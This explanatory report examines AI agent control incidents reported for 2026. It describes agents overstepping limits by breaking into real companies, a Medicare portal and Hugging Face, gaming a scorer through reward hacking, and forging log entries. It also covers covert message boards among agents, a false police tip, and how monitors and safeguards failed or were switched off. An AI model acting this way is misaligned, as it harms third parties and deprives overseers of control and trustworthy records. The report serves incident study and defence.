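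*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls might let a developer obey a similar order without cutting off all users.

### What the deployer controls

Deployers usually can't retrain the model, but they decide what it can access. Lemkin's freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent could still delete the database. If the agent had lacked permission to delete anything, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

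Participants at the NIST workshop of May 2026 discussed this problem at some length. NIST's summary, Internal Report 8621, records their views and sets no rules. According to ExecutiveGov, they wanted closer management of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use, and wanted deployers to keep detailed records of their models, agents, data sources and outside suppliers. The TechRadar column by Mitiga's co-founder recommends giving each agent its own identity, with narrow, short-lived access that the deployer can revoke. Such an agent would not inherit an engineer's permissions, and the logs would show whether the agent or the engineer had made a change. This arrangement also means more requests for approval, and people who approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

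The deployer also needs a way to keep working while it looks for the cause. Brennen warns that this search can take weeks and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. A clinic with a faulty booking agent, for instance, might go back to telephone bookings. The choice can be harder when other systems depend on the agent. Robert Saul of AWS, whose talk appears in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), lists the options as stopping an agent mid-task, returning to an earlier model version or isolating a source of information that other systems still use.

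#### Logs

If a vendor hosts the agent, the deployer has to rely on logs from its own sign-in system, cloud services, code and databases. The TechRadar column advises keeping these logs where the agent can't alter them and verifying what the agent reports about its own actions.

Restoring a product can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes a rollback that discards the conversation with the agent along with later changes to the database. A customer who restores deleted data this way may lose the best record of how the agent deleted it, so it makes sense to save a copy of the conversation first.

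Deployers also need to keep logs for longer than they might expect. In one 2026 incident, according to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had little left to check by then. But keeping users' prompts for a long time is a privacy risk. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw this tension between preserving evidence and protecting the information in it. Deployers could compromise by keeping access logs, which usually contain less personal text, for longer than prompts.

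#### Contracts

Much of what a deployer needs after a failure may belong to a model provider, a reseller or a cloud company. ExecutiveGov reports that buying through government or corporate procurement channels can further limit access to information during an incident. Workshop participants therefore wanted contracts to include:

- a duty to notify the customer of incidents;
- a right to audit the vendor;
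- commitments to preserve and share evidence;
- clear contacts along the whole chain of suppliers.

A contract clause that covers only security breaches would not have required any notice of the GPT-4o update, so a deployer that depends on consistent answers should also ask for notice of changes in behaviour. Advance notice would not have helped with Fable 5, because Anthropic had no warning either. An agreed replacement model or the right to leave the contract would have helped customers more. However, small deployers often have to accept a vendor's standard terms. Some deployers also have legal reporting duties regardless of what their contracts say.

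#### What the deployer can't see

Even a deployer with good logs may not know whether the developer has changed the model or whether other customers have the same problem. Rao and colleagues say that poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents hinders every kind of monitoring. Another obstacle they list is the difficulty of keeping logs across systems run by several parties.

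A deployer can detect some changes in a model by recording how the model normally behaves. For example, it might ask the model the same hundred questions each week and compare the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would show that something had changed, but the deployer would still need the developer to explain why.

### Model, software or human configuration

The model is only one part of an AI product. Ordinary software gives it information and carries out its requests, and people decide on the settings and permissions. An error in any of these can produce the same visible failure, but each leaves different evidence:

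- In a model error, the model has adequate information and still gives a false answer or chooses a harmful action. The evidence is the exact input, the model version and the output.
- In a software error, the surrounding program passes on the wrong information, carries out something other than what the model requested, or fails to enforce a block. Investigators can compare the model's request with what the program did.
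- In a configuration error, somebody grants too much access or chooses the wrong setting. The permission records show what the agent could do, and the deployer's policy shows what it was supposed to be able to do.

Investigators can then change one thing at a time in a safe copy of the system. If the harmful action disappears when they correct the permissions, the configuration was at least part of the cause. If several models make the same mistake when given the same input, the input is worth examining more closely.

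These tests are less reliable than they would be for ordinary software, because a model can respond differently to identical input. One rerun without the failure proves very little, so investigators need many runs under the original conditions. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues in his NIST workshop abstract that, before an incident happens, organisations have to capture what they need to reproduce those conditions.

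The Replit case involved more than one kind of error. The false claim about recovery was a model error, since the rollback worked. The deletion was probably a model error too, but it succeeded because neither the software nor the settings prevented it.

The dispute over Kiro is similar. Amazon's account of the permissions explains well how the deletion could go through, but not why the agent chose to delete the system. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the error but points out that an AI agent made it. Based on the published evidence, it is most likely that a person's misconfiguration allowed the deletion and the agent carried it out.

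According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that agents make such mistakes more often than people. To test that claim, outsiders would need the number of errors per change with and without agents, which Amazon's published reply does not include.

Such disputes are common partly because people look for a single cause when several were necessary. The parties also have reasons to prefer different causes. Amazon sells cloud services and promotes Kiro, so it would rather blame a permission setting than the agent. Its internal critics may have motives too, since Gizmodo reports that some engineers resented being steered towards Kiro and away from rival tools. An unnamed employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" (also reported by The Stack), but readers can't tell how much that person saw.

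Better records would settle some of these arguments. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University, another speaker at the NIST workshop, found that records of AI incidents often rely on second-hand accounts and lack basic information about the systems involved. She recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. NIST plans new work on logging, evidence and information sharing, but its road map has no deadlines.

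## Agents that acted without instruction during training and testing

Developers found most of the control incidents disclosed in 2026 by searching old records. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own transcripts, and OpenAI also reviewed its past training and evaluation runs. The organisations whose systems the agents had entered had generally not noticed the intrusions.

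### Three break-ins during hacking exercises

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases found among 141,006 evaluation runs. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment, from the evaluation company Irregular, did have internet access, and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look. The models ran without the safeguards used in Anthropic's released products because the aim was to measure what the models could do.

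In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic considered the impact of this case the most serious of the three.

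Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a security company's scanner, through which the model obtained the company's credentials. It used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded again that it was in a simulation.

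The third model, an internal research model that Anthropic has not named, could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run, after concluding that the system was real.

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. It found all three cases the next day and sent notices on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected the activity.

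### A fourth break-in and a revised explanation

In August, Anthropic was collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found some transcripts that the July search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried eight times to leave the exercise but could not, so it looked for other ways to finish. It came across a machine that belonged to an outside party and took control of it. It then collected credentials, viewed one person's personal information and changed system settings.

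Anthropic responded by widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything around them was simulated. On 9 September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, a harm the July account had left out.

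The new view is based partly on reruns, in which researchers restarted each model from a chosen point in its transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when there were stronger signs that the environment was real, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model, which had looked the best behaved of the three in July, kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

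The July post described the basic events correctly within a week of detection but gave the wrong reason for them, which was corrected about six weeks later. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This explanation has some credibility because it is less flattering than the first, but it is still a company's assessment of its own models. METR has agreed to investigate independently, for eight weeks at first, with access to transcripts and employees.

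### The Medicare statistics portal

In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching public spending on medicine, so it had legitimate access to the internet, and it began by using the portal normally. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

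The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. The agent also read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. The government called the impact relatively minor. Officials judged the agent's contact with three other Australian sites "entirely normal", although one of those contacts included a failed attempt to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

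Emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament give an unusually exact timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

- The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.
- OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
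- Staff first saw the email in a daily check at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September, almost 36 hours later.
- They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Albanese announced it on 24 September. He complained about OpenAI's delay but said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

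The widely reported figure of 84 days between the breach and the notice is probably one day too high. It seems to be counted from the US date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the notice, 10 September. The gap is 83 days by either country's calendar.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

After its search for serious break-ins, Anthropic looked for milder cases in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts these cases into four groups: running commands on a server through a flaw in its software, submitting sensitive forms, accessing restricted data, and working around limits in a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the practical effects were minimal and that it notified every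 agency involved.

In the best-known case, 20 incomplete visa applications reached a live US State Department website. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted them after practice versions of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them, and nobody broke into its systems. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026) reports that Anthropic contacted officials on 8 October.

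The sources disagree about when this happened. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. Cross and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) put both months in 2026. For the 19 applications, 2026 is more likely, because two outlets give that year and PJ Media's order of months is odd for a mistake about a single year, but neither Anthropic's post nor its description of the forms settles it. If PJ Media is right, the department did not hear about most of the applications for more than 13 months.

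On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out, and one of the pages was about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched "the description", though the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

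The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police still called a two-month wait "unacceptable". The full wait was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72.

Search Engine Journal also describes cases that drew less attention. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a way to run commands on the university's server and completed its calculations there. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that a government body charges for, once during an evaluation and once while working for an Anthropic researcher in ordinary internal use.

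### Cases at other developers

Irregular's evaluations also produced incidents at Meta and Google. In the Meta case, a model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

OpenAI disclosed further cases in September. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, counts six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by OpenAI's models. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI's agents interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

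The same article mentions a crude, failed attack on a US Education Department website. Transluce, an outside research laboratory, recorded the attempt and linked the agents to OpenAI only tentatively.

### How long each stage took

The table lists the cases with enough published dates to compare. The numbers in brackets are days since the event. Where a source gives only the month, the range covers every possible day.

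| Agent and action | Harm found | Event (2026) | Developer detected it | Developer told the affected party | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 took over an outside party's machine | Stolen credentials, one person's details viewed, changed settings | January | August (182–242) | By 9 September (at most 251) | 9 September (221–251) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs | Stolen credentials, copied user data, deleted records | April or later | 24 July (at most 114) | From 27 July | 30 July (at most 120) |
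| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package | 15 systems ran it; access to a security company's systems | April or later | 24 July (at most 114) | From 27 July | 30 July (at most 120) |
| Internal Anthropic model broke into a company's application | Unauthorised access, then the model stopped | April or later | 24 July (at most 114) | From 27 July | 30 July (at most 120) |
| Claude submitted 20 visa applications | None processed | May (one) and August (19) | Late September | 8 October (130–160 for May, 38–68 for August) | 9 October |
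| OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal | Non-public files read; no sign of access to patient records | 19 June | By 12 August (at most 54) | 10 September (83) | 24 September (97) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip | None found; a filter marked it as spam | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | 9 October (83) |

Anthropic says only that the earliest of its July cases dates to April, so the table can't show which case that was. It sent all three notices on 27 July. It could not contact one of the organisations at first, but had reached it by 9 September. The detection date for the visa applications comes from a White House statement in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary). The statement says that Anthropic discovered various incidents in late September, but doesn't date each one.

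In the Philadelphia case, about nine-tenths of the delay came before detection. Anthropic could have shortened it by reading its transcripts sooner, but a faster notification procedure would have saved nine days at most. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August at the latest and sent notice 29 days later, so more than a third of the delay came after the company had documented the breach. Anthropic took three days to send its notices in July, when it had three organisations to contact and the events were more serious.

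Early notice would have helped the owners of the stolen credentials more than the police. By July the credentials had been in Anthropic's records for up to about three months, and during that time their owners had no reason to change them. The police lost little by hearing late about the message, because their filter had already caught it.

### Unsanctioned actions in government tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also seen such behaviour. It carried out 122 test runs in July 2026, and in 10 of them (about one in twelve) it recorded a total of 19 unsanctioned actions.

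Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI case, also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the institute. Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts from that test too. The institute's observation is useful because a faulty scenario at Irregular can't explain it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 collected 44 incidents, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure prompted developers to search their transcripts.

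### What the cases have in common

All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in evaluations from one supplier and involved the same mistake about internet access. The Next Web concludes that this is a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. There is a good case for this view, because the agents could not have reached anyone from sealed environments, and one careful check of the connection might have prevented all four break-ins.

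The supplier's misconfiguration doesn't explain the Medicare breach, the visa applications or the murder tip, since the agents in those cases had internet access because their tasks required it. It also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Internet access gave the agents the opportunity to do harm, but the reruns suggest that the models' own tendencies were also a major cause.

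Many of the agents were also working on a task that they could not complete as set:

- Opus 4.6 had broken its own target.
- Opus 4.7 and the internal research model could not reach theirs.
- The practice visa forms did not load.
- The Medicare portal refused the data that the agent asked for.
- The university's tool returned an error.

Anthropic calls the behaviour in most of its October cases "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is hard to train away because a user who asks an agent to fix a program generally wants it to try a second method when the first fails. The agent has to learn to distinguish a method that has failed from one that isn't allowed. Opus 4.6 did try to stop, and a working exit from the exercise might have prevented that break-in.

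The murder tip doesn't fit this pattern, because nothing blocked the model and it broke no written instruction. It counts as a control incident under the American agencies' definition only if "do not send false evidence to the police" is an implicit limit. That limit is surely implicit, but an operator can't list every such limit in a prompt. Anthropic has since extended its cutoff of live internet access to all internal evaluations, which avoids the need for such a list but makes the tests less like the work agents do for customers.

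### Why the counts are not rates

The number of incidents divided by the number of runs is a poor measure of how safe the models are, because it depends on which kinds of runs are included. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. After the August search, the figure would be seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work, in most of which an agent had little chance of attacking anyone.

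Rates of misbehaviour are far higher in deliberate tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the researchers designed the situation to provoke this behaviour, the percentages are useful for comparing models but don't show how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary tasks such as booking flights.

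Even the original exercises were far from typical. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. Developers also run these evaluations with reduced safeguards.

The total also depends on what is counted. Opus 4.7's attack was one incident but took place over four runs. The visa applications could be one incident, two or 20. The British institute's results come to 19 actions or 10 runs. METR's 44 incidents can't be added to these figures or compared with them without a common unit.

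A count also depends on how hard the developer looked. Anthropic's total rose in August because it found transcripts it had overlooked, and again in October because it started to include milder events. Many of the added events were months old. The count of roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October has the same weakness. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have searched, so ranking companies by disclosed incidents could put the most diligent searchers at the bottom. For a fair comparison, developers would need to search the same kinds of runs, with the same method, for the same kinds of events.

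## The Hugging Face intrusion, from first warning to public report

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted developers to search their old records. It is also the best-documented control incident so far. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, which Willison (2026) calls a crash course in modern security in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside assessment for METR and the research group Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They based it on six days at OpenAI's offices and on records that OpenAI supplied. All times below are in UTC.

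### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was testing both GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to customers, and an internal research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to the research model.

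The models ran without three safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products:

- classifiers, which detect and block dangerous hacking work;
- the standard system prompts, which encourage a model to stay within bounds;
- auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out.

OpenAI switched off the classifiers to measure what the models could do, as Anthropic did in its hacking exercises. That is a weaker reason for omitting the system prompts, because an instruction to stay within bounds needn't make an agent worse at the permitted task. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that restoring the production prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task.

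### Warnings in May and June

Agents in OpenAI's research environment could download software packages from an internal server that many of them shared. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the server, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent used the server to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

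By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The team could have asked for a halt to the training or alerted the company's security staff. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did, but the agents were still using the board a month later. Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used six users' logins, which were already exposed online, to write to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

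On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. They could have stopped the run, but the on-call staff advised that this wasn't necessary. The agents kept their administrator access for another week.

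That decision on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The responders already knew which test the activity came from and how the agents were communicating, and the entry into Hugging Face was still two weeks away.

### The outage and a quick restart

The agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found an administrator account and programs that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt server running without the shared login and had blocked the functions the agents had abused. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

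OpenAI then had to decide whether to find out why the agents had attacked the server before restarting the tests. It restarted them on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The responders had identified the board on 27 June, but this information apparently had not reached the people who decided on the restart.

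The rebuild erased the messages but didn't change the research model, which had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were available. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined. They had a new message board the same day.

### From 8 to 13 July

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the main message board over the next five days and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acted as coordinators, and one of them gave others hundreds of assignments.

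The agents combined logins that people had left exposed online with flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, and worked outward from there. The main events were:

- On 10 July an agent found 14 users' logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.
- At 04:38 on 11 July agents obtained confidential settings from one of Hugging Face's production servers.
- At 16:07 that day they ran their first command on a production server. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.
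- At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs but don't know which one.
- On 13 July the remaining agents downloaded source code, and Hugging Face shut them out.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals from the company's reconstruction. Of roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 took place on the 11th, a Saturday. Hugging Face puts the agents' time inside its own systems at roughly two and a half days, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

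OpenAI reports no alert during these days, so its responders had no decision to make. It says its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but hard to test fairly, because OpenAI improved its search for such behaviour after studying this incident. The page would also have helped only if responders had acted on it, and they did not stop the run on 27 June.

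### Hugging Face responds to an unknown attacker

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

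The responders had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It says the analysis then took hours instead of days, and it advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

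Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after shutting the agents out. It knew by then that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but not who ran it or which model it used. It suggested that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but neither was right. It recommended that users replace their access tokens, which was sound advice whoever the attacker was, and said that it was still checking whether customer data was affected. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

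OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether its data was safe. It could also have compared the published description of the attack with the activity in its tests. Agents had taken administrator control of OpenAI's rebuilt server on 13 July, but OpenAI reports no alert about that until 19 July. Hugging Face had traces of the attack that included the name of an OpenAI server, though neither company says when Hugging Face recognised it. If the two had exchanged technical details on 17 July, they might have connected the attack to OpenAI's tests three days earlier.

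### The alert on 19 July and the matching credentials

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the package server. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of the machine running the server. Some of these agents were using a different research model and had found keys and code that earlier agents left behind. At 17:34, an agent solved its original challenge.

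On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two during its own response. The two matching credentials pointed to a possible connection but did not prove one. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the same outside account and the OpenAI server's name, which made the evidence for a connection much stronger.

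OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July, ten days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems. In its statement, quoted by Pixel Envy, OpenAI called the research model "pre-release". The August report calls it a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Readers of the July statement could reasonably have expected the model to become a product.

### The harm found and not found

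The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the harm Hugging Face reports, which includes access to five customer datasets that appeared to be linked to benchmark challenges and solutions, and to one internal database. The company's controls blocked 84 attempts to open stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still obtained one file containing 136 keys.

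Dubach warns against treating the five datasets as the full extent of the intrusion, because that number covers only the customer content that Hugging Face identified. The customer whose dataset an agent copied suffered a different kind of harm from the company that had to replace its credentials.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the finding about public content on 20 July. According to OpenAI, the agents did alter a private code repository and propose a change to it, but the change never went into a release.

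The attack affected two other parties. The agents used an exposed login to store stolen material in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. They also broke into a customer's machine at Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### The behaviours OpenAI blames

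OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It searched its training records for earlier signs and describes four behaviours:

- Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. In one training task an agent had to rebuild a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.
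- The models learned to probe their surroundings for tools that nobody had meant them to use, especially when the expected tools did not work.
- They rarely gave up. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group.
- They set up their own channels for communication. OpenAI had trained them to cooperate through an official tool and believes that the habit spread to situations without one.

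Given this explanation, the incident seems less unusual than the word "rare" suggests. OpenAI's own review found that cheating and probing became more common during the training that produced the research model. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases rose sharply.

The accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Hugging Face also believes they were trying to cheat the test, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task within four hours. They didn't submit those answers because they believed the scorer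 would read their transcripts and reject anything obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

The outside account is more convincing on this point because it explains why the agents kept going after they had the answers. It also implies that locking away the solutions would not have removed their motive. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most of those active on the board joined in because they thought it would help the group.

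The two August reports also appear to conflict over the agents' attempts to falsify their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. In these entries, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the examples were small tests. The two statements may refer to different logs, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

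### The missed near misses

OpenAI acknowledges, with hindsight, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but does not say which. The failed attempt on 8 May was a near miss, though there is no sign that anyone noticed it at the time. The internet access in May and the server takeover in June went further, and both would probably count as control incidents under the American agencies' October definition.

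All of these events were near misses for Hugging Face. A register limited to harm outside the developer would have left them out, even though the agents had already done most of what they did later, including sharing information, escaping through the package server and using other people's logins. OpenAI staff saw parts of this pattern on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. The evidence was stronger each time, but OpenAI seems to have handled the events separately until 20 July.

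### Containment and promised changes

OpenAI cut off the agents in stages:

- On 19 July it began stopping the active ExploitGym runs.
- On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 folders used for messages and blocked ExploitGym completely. It also cut the research environment's outside connections and removed the package server from it.
- By 23 July it had reported all work with the research model's family shut down and had locked the weights.
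- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because the version was little used.

A version of the model family was still available six days after OpenAI had reported the family shut down, which shows how hard it can be to withdraw a model even inside one company.

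OpenAI has also promised lasting changes, some of which it had already made by August. High-risk tests must now run in more strongly isolated environments, with two separate layers of network controls and no route to the open internet. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation, and aims to cover all work in which a model has tools. It will also test internal-only models for dangerous behaviour and set thresholds for intervening during training. A new response plan will specify who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

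OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page a responder at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

The rule reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when the run continued even though the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July, a pause within half an hour of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule applies only to alerts that OpenAI classes as severe, and in August OpenAI was still developing the criteria for escalation. The June alert began as a report of network scanning, which might not have been classed as severe.

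## Detecting an incident, keeping the evidence and restarting safely

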